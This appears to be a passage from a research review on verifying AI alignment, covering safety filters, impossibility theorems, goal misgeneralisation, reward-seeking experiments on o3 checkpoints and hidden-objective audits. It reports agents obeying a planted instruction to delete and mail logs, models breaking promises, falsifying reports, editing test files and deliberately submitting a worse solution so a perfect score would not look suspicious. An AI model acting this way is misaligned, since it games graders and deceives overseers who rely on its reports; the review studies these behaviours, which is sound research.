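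For example, with 4,000 observations of a call that has two possible results, 96 combinations of state and action, and 95 per cent confidence overall, the range extends about 3.2 percentage points on either side of the estimate. If the call misfired in 12 per cent of the logs, the calculation allows for a rate of up to 15.2 per cent. If the logs contain too few observations of a call, the calculation uses the worst result that the engineers listed as possible. In a test file system, a simpler filter treated the estimated probabilities as exact and certified zero risk, yet an adversarial controller caused harm every time with that filter in place.

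The final bound holds for every controller the filter admits, however the controller makes decisions. It assumes that the chosen facts capture everything relevant about the past, that the engineers have listed every possible result of each call, that stopping is always safe, and that the environment responds the same way to every agent. Baheri and Wei tested whether the past mattered beyond the chosen facts. Their test detected the omission when they deleted the fact about confirmation, but they stress that passing the test can't prove that a list of facts is sufficient.

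The experiment tested seven controllers, six of them based on language models, for 150 episodes each. In 39 of each controller's episodes, a hidden instruction told the agent to delete the production logs and mail them out. The most harmful controller caused harm in 84.7 per cent of episodes without the filter. With the filter, no controller caused harm in any of the 1,050 episodes, which puts the average rate below 0.29 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. One of the smaller models also completed its task more often with the filter, in 38.7 per cent of episodes instead of 3.3 per cent, because the filter made it go back and ask for confirmation.

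We can measure from logs how often a call fails, but judging whether an outcome is harmful requires someone to define harm first. Baheri and Wei's method therefore uses statistics to bound the errors in the learned part and leaves the specification to people. An agent can follow the rules by asking for confirmation and still write something foolish.

Baheri and Wei's certificate is valid for every controller, so, like the braking car's, it gives no information about any controller's aims. It covers both the scripted agent, which never tried to delete the logs, and a model that tried whenever the hidden instruction required it. The filter's record of blocked actions distinguished these two, so it may be better evidence about an agent's behaviour than the certificate. But the record would not reveal an agent that wanted to delete the logs and knew the filter would stop it.

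### Tracking a score and measuring harm

Filters leave the model's weights unchanged, but control theory could also guide training. *Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) argues that formal optimal control should be central to alignment research. In its toy example, the state is the model's weights, the control is the training update, and the output is a safety score, such as a toxicity score. The score is a known linear function of the weights plus random noise. A standard technique estimates the weights from the noisy scores and chooses updates that keep an expected penalty low. The penalty includes the distance between the score and a target.

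Perrier's rule for updating the weights doesn't contain the target, which appears only in a separate correction to the model's output. With a single weight and equal penalties on the weight and the update, the rule removes about 62 per cent of the weight at each step, so the score approaches zero whatever the target is. An easy fix is to steer the weights towards values that produce the target score.

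A repaired controller could provably track its target, but that would not show that the score measures harm. Suppose one weight, w₁, determines how harmful the model's answers are, and another, w₂, determines how politely it phrases them. The classifier mistakes politeness for harmlessness, so the score is w₁ − w₂. At first w₁ is 0.8 and w₂ is 0, and the target score is 0. The smallest change to the weights that reaches the target lowers w₁ to 0.4 and raises w₂ to 0.4. The score then equals the target, but the answers are still half as harmful as before, only phrased more politely.

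Perrier considers a similar objection based on Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. He replies that the objection applies to every method based on optimisation, and that robust control has tools for uncertain models and adversaries. These tools need a bound on the error, but control can change the error. If designers noticed that the score was now 0.4 too low and aimed for −0.4 to compensate, the smallest change from the original weights would set w₁ to 0.2 and w₂ to 0.6. Harm would fall, but the score would then be 0.6 too low. A useful bound would have to cover all the weights the controller might choose, and designers could establish it only by checking the score against something else.

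### When the target moves

The discussion so far has assumed that people's values stay fixed while machines try to learn them. Großmann objects that social norms change, sometimes within decades, and that AI systems may help to change them. He uses the term *performative target shift* for cases where a system's actions influence the values by which people will later judge it. For instance, people who interact with AI agents every day may gradually become more willing to let them act on their own.

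Suppose a heating controller aims to close the gap between the room's temperature and the dial setting, and can send messages to the occupant. If the room is at 17 degrees and the dial is at 20, the controller can heat the room or persuade the occupant that 17 is healthier, so that they turn the dial down. A proof that the gap will shrink to zero is consistent with either method.

This kind of influence can be benign. When Pandya and colleagues had their filter advise a simulated driver who listened only to urgent warnings, the filter learned to stress the danger and write the recommended action in capitals. A good passenger might do the same, but the result also shows that training on outcomes can teach a system to influence people.

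One reply, which Großmann attributes to Gabriel and Keeling, is to align AI with principles that come from a fair process rather than with a fixed set of values. Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming that one value system is correct, but points out that somebody must then define a fair process. The change would still help with a proof, because the specification can remain "the agent acts only on principles that the process has approved" while the principles change. Engineers might also prove that the agent can't alter the record of what the process approved. Proving that it doesn't manipulate the participants would be much harder, because that requires a model of how people respond to arguments.

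Another reply is to keep the agent uncertain about its target and let it learn from what people do. Großmann traces this approach to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. In the off-switch game, this uncertainty gave the robot a reason to defer. Großmann objects that behaviour is incomplete evidence of what people intend or value. The off-switch theorem also assumes that the person's utility is unknown but fixed. If the controller has persuaded an occupant to like 17 degrees, the occupant will turn the dial down, and the controller will correctly infer that the occupant now wants 17. No amount of data about the dial can establish whether the controller should serve the earlier preference or the later one.

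## Theorems on the limits of any verifier

Even if people agreed on which preference the heating controller should serve, somebody would still have to check that it does. Several recent papers argue that no verifier can reliably check whether an AI is aligned. Most of them build on older theorems about how fast a verifier can be or whether it can always reach an answer.

### Networks that encode puzzles

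In 2017 Katz and colleagues, who developed the solver Reluplex, proved that verifying properties of ReLU networks is *NP-complete*. A computer can quickly check a solution to any problem in the class NP, such as a completed sudoku, but finding one may take very long. "Quickly" means in *polynomial time*, where the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the problem's size. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Most theorists believe no such method exists, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP.

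The idea of the proof is to turn a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle lists conditions such as "a or b or not c", and a solution makes each variable true or false so that every condition holds. The network's inputs are the variables, which can take any value from 0 (false) to 1 (true). Its output is the sum of two kinds of terms:

- for the condition "a or b or not c": 1 − ReLU(c − a − b), which is 0 if a and b are 0 and c is 1, and is 1 for every other choice of zeros and ones
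- for each variable a: ReLU(1 − 2a) + ReLU(2a − 1), which is 1 if a is exactly 0 or 1, and less than 1 in between

No term can exceed 1, so with 80 conditions and 20 variables, the output can reach 100 only if the puzzle has a solution. Proving that the output always stays below 100 would prove that the puzzle has no solution. A fast verifier for all ReLU networks would therefore also give a fast way to determine whether any such puzzle has a solution.

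"Worst case" can refer here to inputs or to networks. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) uses the worst case over one agent's inputs, counting the agent as safe only if it provably causes no catastrophe on any possible input. NP-completeness concerns the worst case over networks. If P ≠ NP, every verifier that is always right must be slow on some networks, but the network somebody wants to deploy may be easy to verify. Three interval calculations were enough for the two-neuron controller, and the best tool in the 2026 competition settled 94 per cent of the problems in the main track.

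### Programs that no procedure can sort

Alan Turing's result on the *halting problem* shows that no algorithm, even with unlimited time, can tell for every program whether it will ever stop. Suppose such a predictor existed. Somebody could then write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and does the opposite, looping forever if the prediction is "stops" and stopping if it is "loops". The predictor would be wrong about this program, so no such predictor exists.

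Rice's theorem (1953) extends this to every property of a program's input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the standard proof. Suppose a verifier could tell which programs give every customer the right opening hours. We could then find out whether any program M ever stops by building a new program that runs M, discards the result, and then gives every customer the right hours. If M never stops, the new program never answers anybody, so the verifier's verdict on the new program would reveal whether M stops. No procedure can do that for every M, so the verifier cannot exist. If a program that never answers has the property being checked, the same argument works with a new program that runs M and then behaves like a program that lacks the property.

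Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that always stops with the right answer for every program, but it allows proofs about particular programs. *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) compares this with mathematics, where no procedure can sort all statements into provable and unprovable ones, yet people routinely prove particular theorems. A proof also does not have to check the possible histories one by one, as the thermostat's two cases showed.

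A single program can still be very hard to certify. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a short program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. This program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so certifying it means proving the conjecture. Kang and Kim add that some safe programs have no proof of safety in a given system of axioms. An engineer can't tell from the theorems whether a particular agent is one of these programs.

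### The trilemma

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) argues that no verifier of alignment can be sound, complete and *tractable* (finishing in polynomial time). A verifier can have any two of these properties. An exhaustive solver can be sound and complete but slow. A verifier that gives no verdict on difficult cases can be sound and fast. One that passes every system is complete and fast, but its approval is no evidence of alignment.

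Agarwal gives two arguments that all three are impossible together, and either would be enough on its own. The *semantic barrier* is the theorems of Rice and of Katz and colleagues. The *statistical barrier* is that a fast verifier can try only finitely many inputs, and some misaligned system will give the same answers on those inputs as an aligned one.

To illustrate them, Agarwal uses systems with one parameter θ between 0 and 1. The input x is also between 0 and 1, and the system outputs 1 if x is greater than θ and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05, so that it outputs 1 on at least 95 per cent of inputs. Suppose a verifier tests the nine inputs 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9. Every system with θ below 0.1 outputs 1 on all nine. The verifier can't distinguish θ = 0.01 from θ = 0.09, so if it is sound it must reject both, along with every other aligned system, an interval of length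 0.05. Agarwal proves that for any n inputs, some choice of the boundary between aligned and misaligned forces a sound verifier to reject an interval of aligned systems of length at least 1/(2(n + 1)).

This example doesn't support a general limit on verifiers. A verifier that reads θ can compare it with 0.05 and decide at once. Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the system itself, but the proof of the statistical barrier assumes that the verdict depends only on the system's answers. Even a verifier that can only try inputs needs just one, 0.05, if it knows the specification. That input gives the right verdict for every system except the one with θ exactly 0.05. The proof of the gap avoids this by choosing the boundary after the verifier has chosen its inputs.

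The statistical barrier therefore limits testing, as does the earlier theorem on agents that can recognise a test. The limit is still serious for a language model because nobody knows which single input would be decisive. But a verifier that reads the weights can cover infinitely many inputs with a finite calculation, as interval propagation did for every x between −1 and 1.

The two barriers are therefore also less independent than Agarwal claims. If P equaled NP, a verifier that reads the weights could check any ReLU network against a linear specification on a bounded region in polynomial time. The statistical barrier would not stop this verifier, so only the semantic barrier would remain.

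Agarwal also trained a small network, with 32 hidden neurons, to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square of inputs. Interval propagation certified boxes covering up to 49 per cent of the square and failed on those covering 64 per cent or more. Agarwal interprets this failure as the predicted gap. But the network was wrong at about 5 per cent of the points on a test grid, so it may not have met the specification on the whole square. Interval propagation succeeded on the two-neuron controller because the boxes were split, and this experiment didn't split them, so it measures how loose one simple method is.

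### Finite machines and machines that rewrite themselves

Real computers have finite memory, so checking every state of any one system would in principle avoid the limit set by Rice's theorem. Gumbau Mezquita agrees but notes that the check can be infeasible. Chess, for example, has finitely many positions, but far too many for anyone to examine.

Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide, for every sentence of first-order logic, whether the sentence is true in all finite structures. Gumbau Mezquita concludes from this that nobody can certify safety across all possible hardware. Like Rice's theorem, Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out a single method that works for every specification, but it still allows proofs of particular specifications. For example, an engineer may be able to prove by induction that a particular program never overwrites a certain file, whatever the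 size of the computer's memory.

Gumbau Mezquita's main new theorem is about systems that modify themselves. Suppose a fixed rule turns each program into its next version, and turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. Suppose also that a program that never outputs anything counts as unsafe, and that its next version does too. Then no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether the program and its next version are either both safe or both unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this property.

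The paper then draws the stronger conclusion that even if we know a system is safe now, no algorithm can tell whether its next version will be, but this doesn't follow. In the paper's own example, a program is "safe" if it answers every input, and the next version keeps the answer to input 0 and drops all the others. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is right about every system known to be safe. The only difficulty is finding out whether the original program was safe.

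The stronger conclusion does hold for some other rules. Suppose "safe" means answering question 0, and the next version gives every question the answer that the old version gave to question 1. The next version is then safe exactly when the old version answers question 1, and no algorithm can decide this for every program, even among programs known to answer question 0. Whether a self-modifying agent is predictable therefore depends on how it modifies itself.

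Gumbau Mezquita also argues that AI supervisors can't solve the problem, because a supervisor that could check a general agent would need a supervisor of its own. This theorem assumes that every supervisor modifies itself under a rule that can make it unsafe, so it doesn't cover a fixed proof checker, such as the 300-line program in Tegmark's proposal.

### Fixed rulebooks

Pérez-Acle considers a gatekeeper that reads the programs an AI agent writes and decides which may run. The gatekeeper has one list of permitted programs and one of forbidden programs, and every entry needs finite evidence that a machine can check. The table shows which rules allow such evidence for every violation and which allow it for every program that complies.

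| Rule | Evidence for every violation? | Evidence for every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| never perform a forbidden action | yes | no |
| never let published output depend on a secret | no | no |
| eventually answer every request | no | no |

A finite record of a program's behavior can prove that the program broke the first rule, if the record contains the forbidden action, but it can't prove that the program will never perform that action. A finite record can neither prove nor disprove that a program follows the third rule, which requires that every request eventually get an answer, because it can't cover infinitely many requests or show that a request will never be answered.

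For any sound rulebook, Pérez-Acle can construct a safe program that the rulebook cannot certify. The program searches all possible certificates for one that proves its own safety, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. A sound rulebook can't contain such a certificate, because the program would then be unsafe, so the search never ends and the program never does anything forbidden. The program is only slightly longer than the rulebook's checker.

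Ordinary programs are much easier to check. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6 per cent were unsafe. Running each program for 8 steps missed 30 per cent of the unsafe ones among the longest programs, which had 24 instructions. Running each for 128 steps missed no unsafe programs of any length. This is reassuring about programs with accidental faults, but not about an agent that writes programs to get past the gatekeeper.

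### NIST's announcement and the argument from complexity

On 9 June 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can protect an AI system against every adversarial prompt. The proof appears in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026), in the May-June issue of the magazine IEEE Security & Privacy.

The argument uses *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. In 1974 Gregory Chaitin showed that a sound proof system can't prove that any string's complexity exceeds a certain limit. Suppose it could prove this for a limit of one million bits. We could then write a program that searches for the first such proof and prints the string it mentions. The program needs about 20 bits to store the number one million, and perhaps 10,000 bits for everything else.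 It would therefore be far shorter than one million bits, which contradicts the proof that no program that short can output the string.

Vassilev's 2025 preprint applies this to prompts that a policy forbids. No checker can confirm the true statement "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than n bits". Vassilev concludes from this that some harmful prompts will get past any policy. But that statement is about program length, and a filter can recognise a prompt as harmful without knowing how far it can be compressed.

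The conclusion is also false as stated, because a filter that passes only ten approved questions is a finite set of guardrails that no adversarial prompt gets through. A theorem that also required the filter to pass every harmless prompt might be true, but it would need a different proof. The preprint's proof of a second version, for prompts of limited length, has a further flaw. In one of its two cases, the supposed truth that the checker fails to confirm is false, so the checker is correct not to confirm it.

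NIST recommends constantly searching for new attacks, updating the guardrails, and preparing to recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The advice is sensible, and the success of real attacks is a better reason to follow it than the theorem is.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) builds on Vassilev's work. Hasan treats an input, an output and a policy as one string x, and proves that for large enough n, a given sound verifier can never prove "x complies with the policy and x has complexity above n". Hasan concludes that no verifier can certify every complex case that complies. But perhaps only the claim about complexity is unprovable. Suppose a policy allows a force of at most 1.5 newtons, and a controller receives a million random digits and outputs a force of 1.2 newtons. Comparing 1.2 with 1.5 proves that the controller complied, however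 complex the digits are.

### Ways around the theorems

Omohundro, Tegmark's co-author, answers arguments from the halting problem by saying that nobody needs to verify arbitrary programs, because engineers can design their systems to be verifiable. Kang and Kim likewise recommend building a system so that its safety is proved before deployment.

Designing programs to be verifiable is a good answer to Rice's theorem, which allows a verifier to reject programs it can't handle. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. The verifier for eBPF, a system for extending an operating system's kernel, admits only extensions it can prove safe, so programmers write extensions that it can check. A neural network is harder to design this way because training sets its weights. Engineers can choose an architecture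 that suits their solvers, or verify the software around the network, but a proof about that software may show very little about the network.

Melo and colleagues (2025) propose restricting AI to architectures that always halt. As Gumbau Mezquita describes their argument, people can in principle completely check a machine that always halts on a finite set of inputs. Language models may already be close to meeting this condition. Agarwal points out that Rice's theorem does not cover language models with fixed context windows and finite precision, although the NP-hardness result still applies.

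Gumbau Mezquita objects that this only moves the difficulty, because a self-modifying agent needs a guarantee for every finite configuration it might turn into. The objection doesn't apply to an agent whose configuration is fixed, but the amount of computation that checking takes is a problem for both kinds of agent. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10^470 possible 100-token prompts, and guaranteeing that it halts on each one doesn't make them any easier to check.

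Pérez-Acle proves that there is sometimes no shortcut for predicting what a program will do. Suppose every program must stop within T steps. A program can run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker finishes early, the program still has time to do this, so a checker that is always right must sometimes use nearly all T steps. This is also a worst case over programs, so an invariant can still prove a particular agent safe without running it on every input.

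Another approach is to require a proof with each program or action, so the agent has to find the proof and people only need to check it. Hasan recommends this as a response to the complexity theorem, which is odd, because the approach requires proofs of statements that Hasan concludes are sometimes unprovable. The approach doesn't depend on that theorem. The braking car's safety filter does something similar by checking one inequality, but somebody had to find the invariant set first.

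Proofs can also be required for self-modification. If a fixed gate allows a change only with a proof that the new version is safe, no safe program becomes unsafe, and Gumbau Mezquita's theorem no longer applies. The agent can keep changing indefinitely as long as it finds proofs. Gumbau Mezquita replies that the agent would have to give up safe actions whose proofs are too complex, and Pérez-Acle shows that any such gate excludes infinitely many safe programs. More capable AI may find more proofs, but Kang and Kim prove that no method of proposing candidate proofs makes it reliable to conclude, after a limited search, that no proof exists.

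The drawback of this approach is usually caution rather than danger, provided that the agent can safely do nothing. A program that edits files can safely wait for a proof, but an autopilot has to keep flying the aircraft while it searches for one.

### The definition that every theorem assumes

All these theorems start with a formal definition of what the verifier should check. Agarwal uses a function that gives each system an alignment score, and Gumbau Mezquita uses a set of safe input-output functions. Pérez-Acle uses a fixed division of programs into permitted and forbidden ones, and leaves open whose values should determine it. The forbidden action in those proofs is a specified event and does not model harm.

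These definitions depend only on behaviour. Under the representational reading, a goal also depends on the agent's internals. Rice's theorem does not cover properties that depend on internals, so it does not settle whether a procedure could read goals from them.

Kang and Kim list four conditions that any proof of safety depends on. The verifier must accept only valid proofs, the axioms must be consistent, the model must match the deployed system, and the formal definition must express what people mean by safety. Even a perfect verifier would not establish the last condition. If the specification required only that the gap between the room temperature and the dial setting close, the verifier would pass a heating controller that persuades the occupant to turn down the dial.

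## Experiments on trained agents and inspection of their internals

Researchers have trained real agents with faults like those of the hypothetical heating controller that talks its occupant into a colder room. The theorems show that an unintended goal could be consistent with an agent's past behavior, and experiments can test whether training produces such a goal.

### The agent that ran past the coin

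The best-known case comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left end of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns a reward of 1. By default the coin is at the right end. Getting the coin and getting to the right end therefore earn the same reward on every level, so training cannot favour one goal over the other.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent stays competent in new surroundings but pursues a goal its designers did not intend.

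It is hard to tell how often the agents ignored the coin, because an agent that runs right will hit many coins by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with an agent trained on 100,000 levels, which still got the moved coin 59.13 per cent of the time, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. On one level, the trained agent reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping against it, with the coin in view behind it.

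To account for agents touching the coin by accident, Langosco and colleagues counted how often their agents would have touched an invisible coin. Even agents trained only with the coin at the end of the level missed the real coin less often than the invisible one. The coin therefore influenced them somewhat, so "move right" describes their goal well but not completely.

More varied training helps. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of the level later collected coins placed anywhere in the level. But designers can only vary the coin's position if they have noticed that the coin is always at the end of the level.

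In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Asking for help improved its results, but with the methods that relied on its internal state, the agent asked only after it had made mistakes. Further investigation suggested that the internal state did not represent the coin at all. If so, the agent could not have had the coin as its goal on the representational reading. It need not have represented the right end of the level instead, since a habit of running right would produce the same behaviour.

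### Changing what a model believes about its grader

During reinforcement learning, an automated *grader* scores a language model's outputs. The model may learn to aim for this score, which is a proxy, instead of what the score is meant to measure. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues call this *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that cares about what they want.

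A model's behavior sometimes reveals that it is seeking reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, describes a case in which a user asked a model for a random odd number. Stray data in the prompt showed that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model answered 4. But capable models often suspect a test when a prompt mentions a grader. One such model sided with the users against the grader because it thought that graders would reward this.

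Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the models' beliefs by further training. They had a language model write about 4,600 documents on what the grader prefers and as many on what another party prefers, in the form of news articles, style guides, meeting transcripts and so on. For example, the grader might prefer list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python), while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. A second copy of the model read documents with the two preferences swapped. If R is the share of programs that use comprehensions, the measure of reward-seeking is

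R(grader prefers comprehensions, leadership prefers loops) − R(grader prefers loops, leadership prefers comprehensions)

A positive number means the model sides with the grader. The documents never describe how AI models behave, so the model can't simply imitate behavior described in them.

The documents include a second party because, in early trials that described only one party's preference, models often assumed that others shared it. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and started writing comprehensions. When the two parties are in direct conflict, this assumption can't explain a model's choice.

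To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. The version trained to please the grader, for example, favoured the grader over users by 81 percentage points. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on average. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the version's training, since the original model already favoured the grader. That explanation is plausible, but someone testing an unfamiliar model could not rely on it.

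### The results for o3

The main experiment used four *checkpoints*, copies saved at different points in a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Højmark and colleagues trained 36 variants of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding-style features, six pairs of parties and two directions. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour over every other party grew from the early to the late checkpoint. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the models had not simply become generally more responsive to authority. The growth was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and uncertain on the other two.

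They then tested behavior more serious than coding style. In one test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then finds that it needs the tool to finish its task. The documents said either that the grader rewards finished tasks and the leadership wants honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finished tasks | Grader rewards honesty |
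|---|---|---|
| early | 40% | 24% |
| late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. A second test, in which the model can avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports, showed the same pattern. Each percentage comes from about 300 attempts, so chance can't explain a difference this large.

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it was given any of the documents, so the documents did not make it dishonest. Those that said the grader wanted honesty made it keep its promise. A developer who saw only those honest answers might have concluded that the model valued honesty.

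Changing the models' beliefs revealed a clear difference between the early and late checkpoints, which would have been harder to see from their written reasoning. On the researchers' other tests for reward-seeking, the two checkpoints hardly differed, writing about graders in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts and acting to please them in 39 to 42 per cent.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that led them to cheat on coding tasks by editing the test files. The average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned the cheating, so gpt-oss-120b, at least, seems to have learned something broader than editing test files.

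Like moving the thermostat's sensor to the windowsill, these experiments separate two goals that had always coincided. They therefore provide evidence about the dispositional reading that watching the original model would not. As with the thermostat, they leave finer distinctions unresolved. A model may want the grader's approval for its own sake or because approval protects some other goal from further training, and Højmark and colleagues' definition deliberately covers both. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several similar motives are about as plausible as reward-seeking, or more so, and carry different risks.

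The result also comes from one training run, and the tested models had been trained on thousands of false documents that the original model had not. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to reproduce the effect on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. Olmo's training may produce less reward-seeking, or the documents may not have worked on it. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their recipe many times and warn that a null result on a new model is ambiguous for this reason.

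Reinforcement learning does seem to change how Olmo responds to tests. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* measured how often Olmo's outputs state that the model is being evaluated. The rate was about 1 per cent during initial training on text. It rose when the model was trained on worked examples, fell sharply in a later stage that used preferences between answers, and rose again with reinforcement learning. A model can detect a test without aiming for a high score, so this result doesn't contradict the failed replication.

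### Which traits reinforcement learning favours

If training can't distinguish a reward-seeker from a model with the intended goal, something else must determine which one it produces. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce *trait selection decomposition*, a mathematical framework for quantifying which pressures in training make a trait more or less common, and test it on several training set-ups.

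A simplified model shows the basic mechanism. Suppose a fraction p of a model's attempts show some trait, and those attempts earn a more reward on average than the others. If training reinforces attempts in proportion to their reward, p changes at a rate proportional to

a · p(1 − p)

A trait that brings no extra reward has a = 0 and does not spread. Rare traits spread slowly even when they increase reward, because p(1 − p) is 0.25 when half the attempts show the trait but only about 0.01 when one in a hundred does. The model's habits before reinforcement learning therefore strongly affect the outcome of training. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, studies this dependence and the associated "rich-get-richer" dynamics.

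Van der Weij and colleagues' framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking. Suppose a model can succeed at a task either with a trick specific to that task or by working out what the grader rewards, and is initially 1,000 times more likely to use the trick. Each round of training doubles the weight of every strategy that succeeded.

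- With 12 rounds on one task, both weights double 12 times, and the trick stays 1,000 times more likely.
- With one round on each of 12 tasks, each trick doubles once, to 2,000. Working out what the grader wants succeeds every time, so its weight doubles 12 times, to 4,096.

After the varied training, the model is about twice as likely to think about the grader as to use the trick. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a more detailed toy model, in which enough variety can make up for a very low initial probability of reward-seeking.

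This complicates the lesson from CoinRun, where variety helped because moving the coin meant that running right no longer earned the reward. Adding more graded tasks doesn't separate pleasing the grader from doing the task well if every grader is accurate. But honest attempts at the task also work across many environments, so the argument doesn't show that training must produce reward-seeking. Whether it does depends on how common each motive is at the start and how well it carries over between tasks. Nobody has measured either in a frontier model precisely enough for a proof.

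### Written reasoning and internal signals

A model sometimes writes down a motive that its answer alone does not reveal. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic documented a case in which a version of Claude Mythos obtained the correct answers without authorisation, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A grader that saw only the solution would have taken it for an ordinary, imperfect attempt.

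A model's written reasoning can also leave its motive unclear. Suppose a model in training believes one answer is right but can tell that its grader prefers another. It writes that giving the grader's preferred answer would prevent training from eroding its honesty, seems to reject this idea, and then gives that answer anyway.

The answer alone wouldn't show whether the model was protecting its honesty, wanted a high score, or had changed its mind. Its reasoning would make protecting its honesty a serious possibility but wouldn't establish it, because the model had apparently dismissed the argument before doing what the argument recommended. A single real case, like the one Anthropic documented, is also almost no evidence of how often models reason this way.

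Researchers can also look for motives that don't appear in a model's written output. A *linear probe* is a weighted sum of a network's internal activity, fitted to predict some fact, such as whether a task is easy to cheat on. If the probe predicts well on new examples, the activity carries information about that fact. In *steering*, researchers shift the activity in a chosen direction and check whether the model's behavior changes.

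Højmark and colleagues summarise findings from Anthropic in 2026 on two models. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activity detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in around 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it. In Claude Fable 5, probes showed that the model represented tasks differently depending on how easy they were to exploit, a difference that grew over training. Steering Fable 5 against its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

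The steering result comes closest to supporting a claim on the representational reading, because a representation of the grader evidently affects what Fable 5 does. But representing the grader is different from having a goal of pleasing it. A careful driver and a habitual speeder may both know where the speed cameras are, and both might drive differently if they forgot. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can think about its overseers and then ignore or even oppose what they want.

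### Searching for a planted objective

Probes work best when researchers already know what they are looking for. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could find a model's goal without being told what it was. They first taught a language model about systematic errors in the reward models that developers use to score answers, then trained it to exploit some of those errors and hide this. The model also exploited errors that this training had never rewarded, which suggests that it had learned the general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

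Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to its weights and training data identified the objective, while the fourth, which could only ask the model questions, did not. The successful teams searched the training data, tried to provoke the model into revealing its objective, and used *sparse autoencoders*, which break a network's activity down into many features that people can try to interpret.

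Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) later released a public replication of the model so that others could test auditing methods on it. They report that methods from the original exercise have since informed audits of production models.

The comparison between teams suggests that auditors do better with access to more than the model's behaviour, though four teams are too few to say how much better. The exercise was also easier than a real audit in one respect, because the training data included documents about the errors the model was exploiting, so a team that searched the data could find a strong clue. A goal that arises on its own, like running right in CoinRun, comes with no such documents. If an audit of a new model finds nothing, the auditors also can't tell how likely they were to miss something, because nobody knows the right answer.

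### Compact proofs

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross and colleagues, 2024) uses an understanding of a network's internals to prove a formal guarantee about the network, which none of the methods described so far does. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to work out which algorithm a network's weights carry out. The networks in the paper are small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) that read a list of numbers and output the largest.

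If each list has four whole numbers from 0 to 63, we can prove how accurate the network is by running it on all 64⁴ lists, or about 16.8 million. This requires no understanding of how the network works, but each additional number in the list multiplies the number of runs by 64.

The network has one layer of *attention*, a mechanism that decides how much each number in the list contributes to the output. It works in two steps. It gives more attention to larger numbers, and it copies whatever it attends to into the output. To see how this helps, suppose one can show three things for every list:

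- The largest number gets at least 90 per cent of the attention.
- Full attention to the largest number would put the right answer at least 10 points ahead of any wrong one.
- Full attention to any other number would put a wrong answer at most 20 points ahead.

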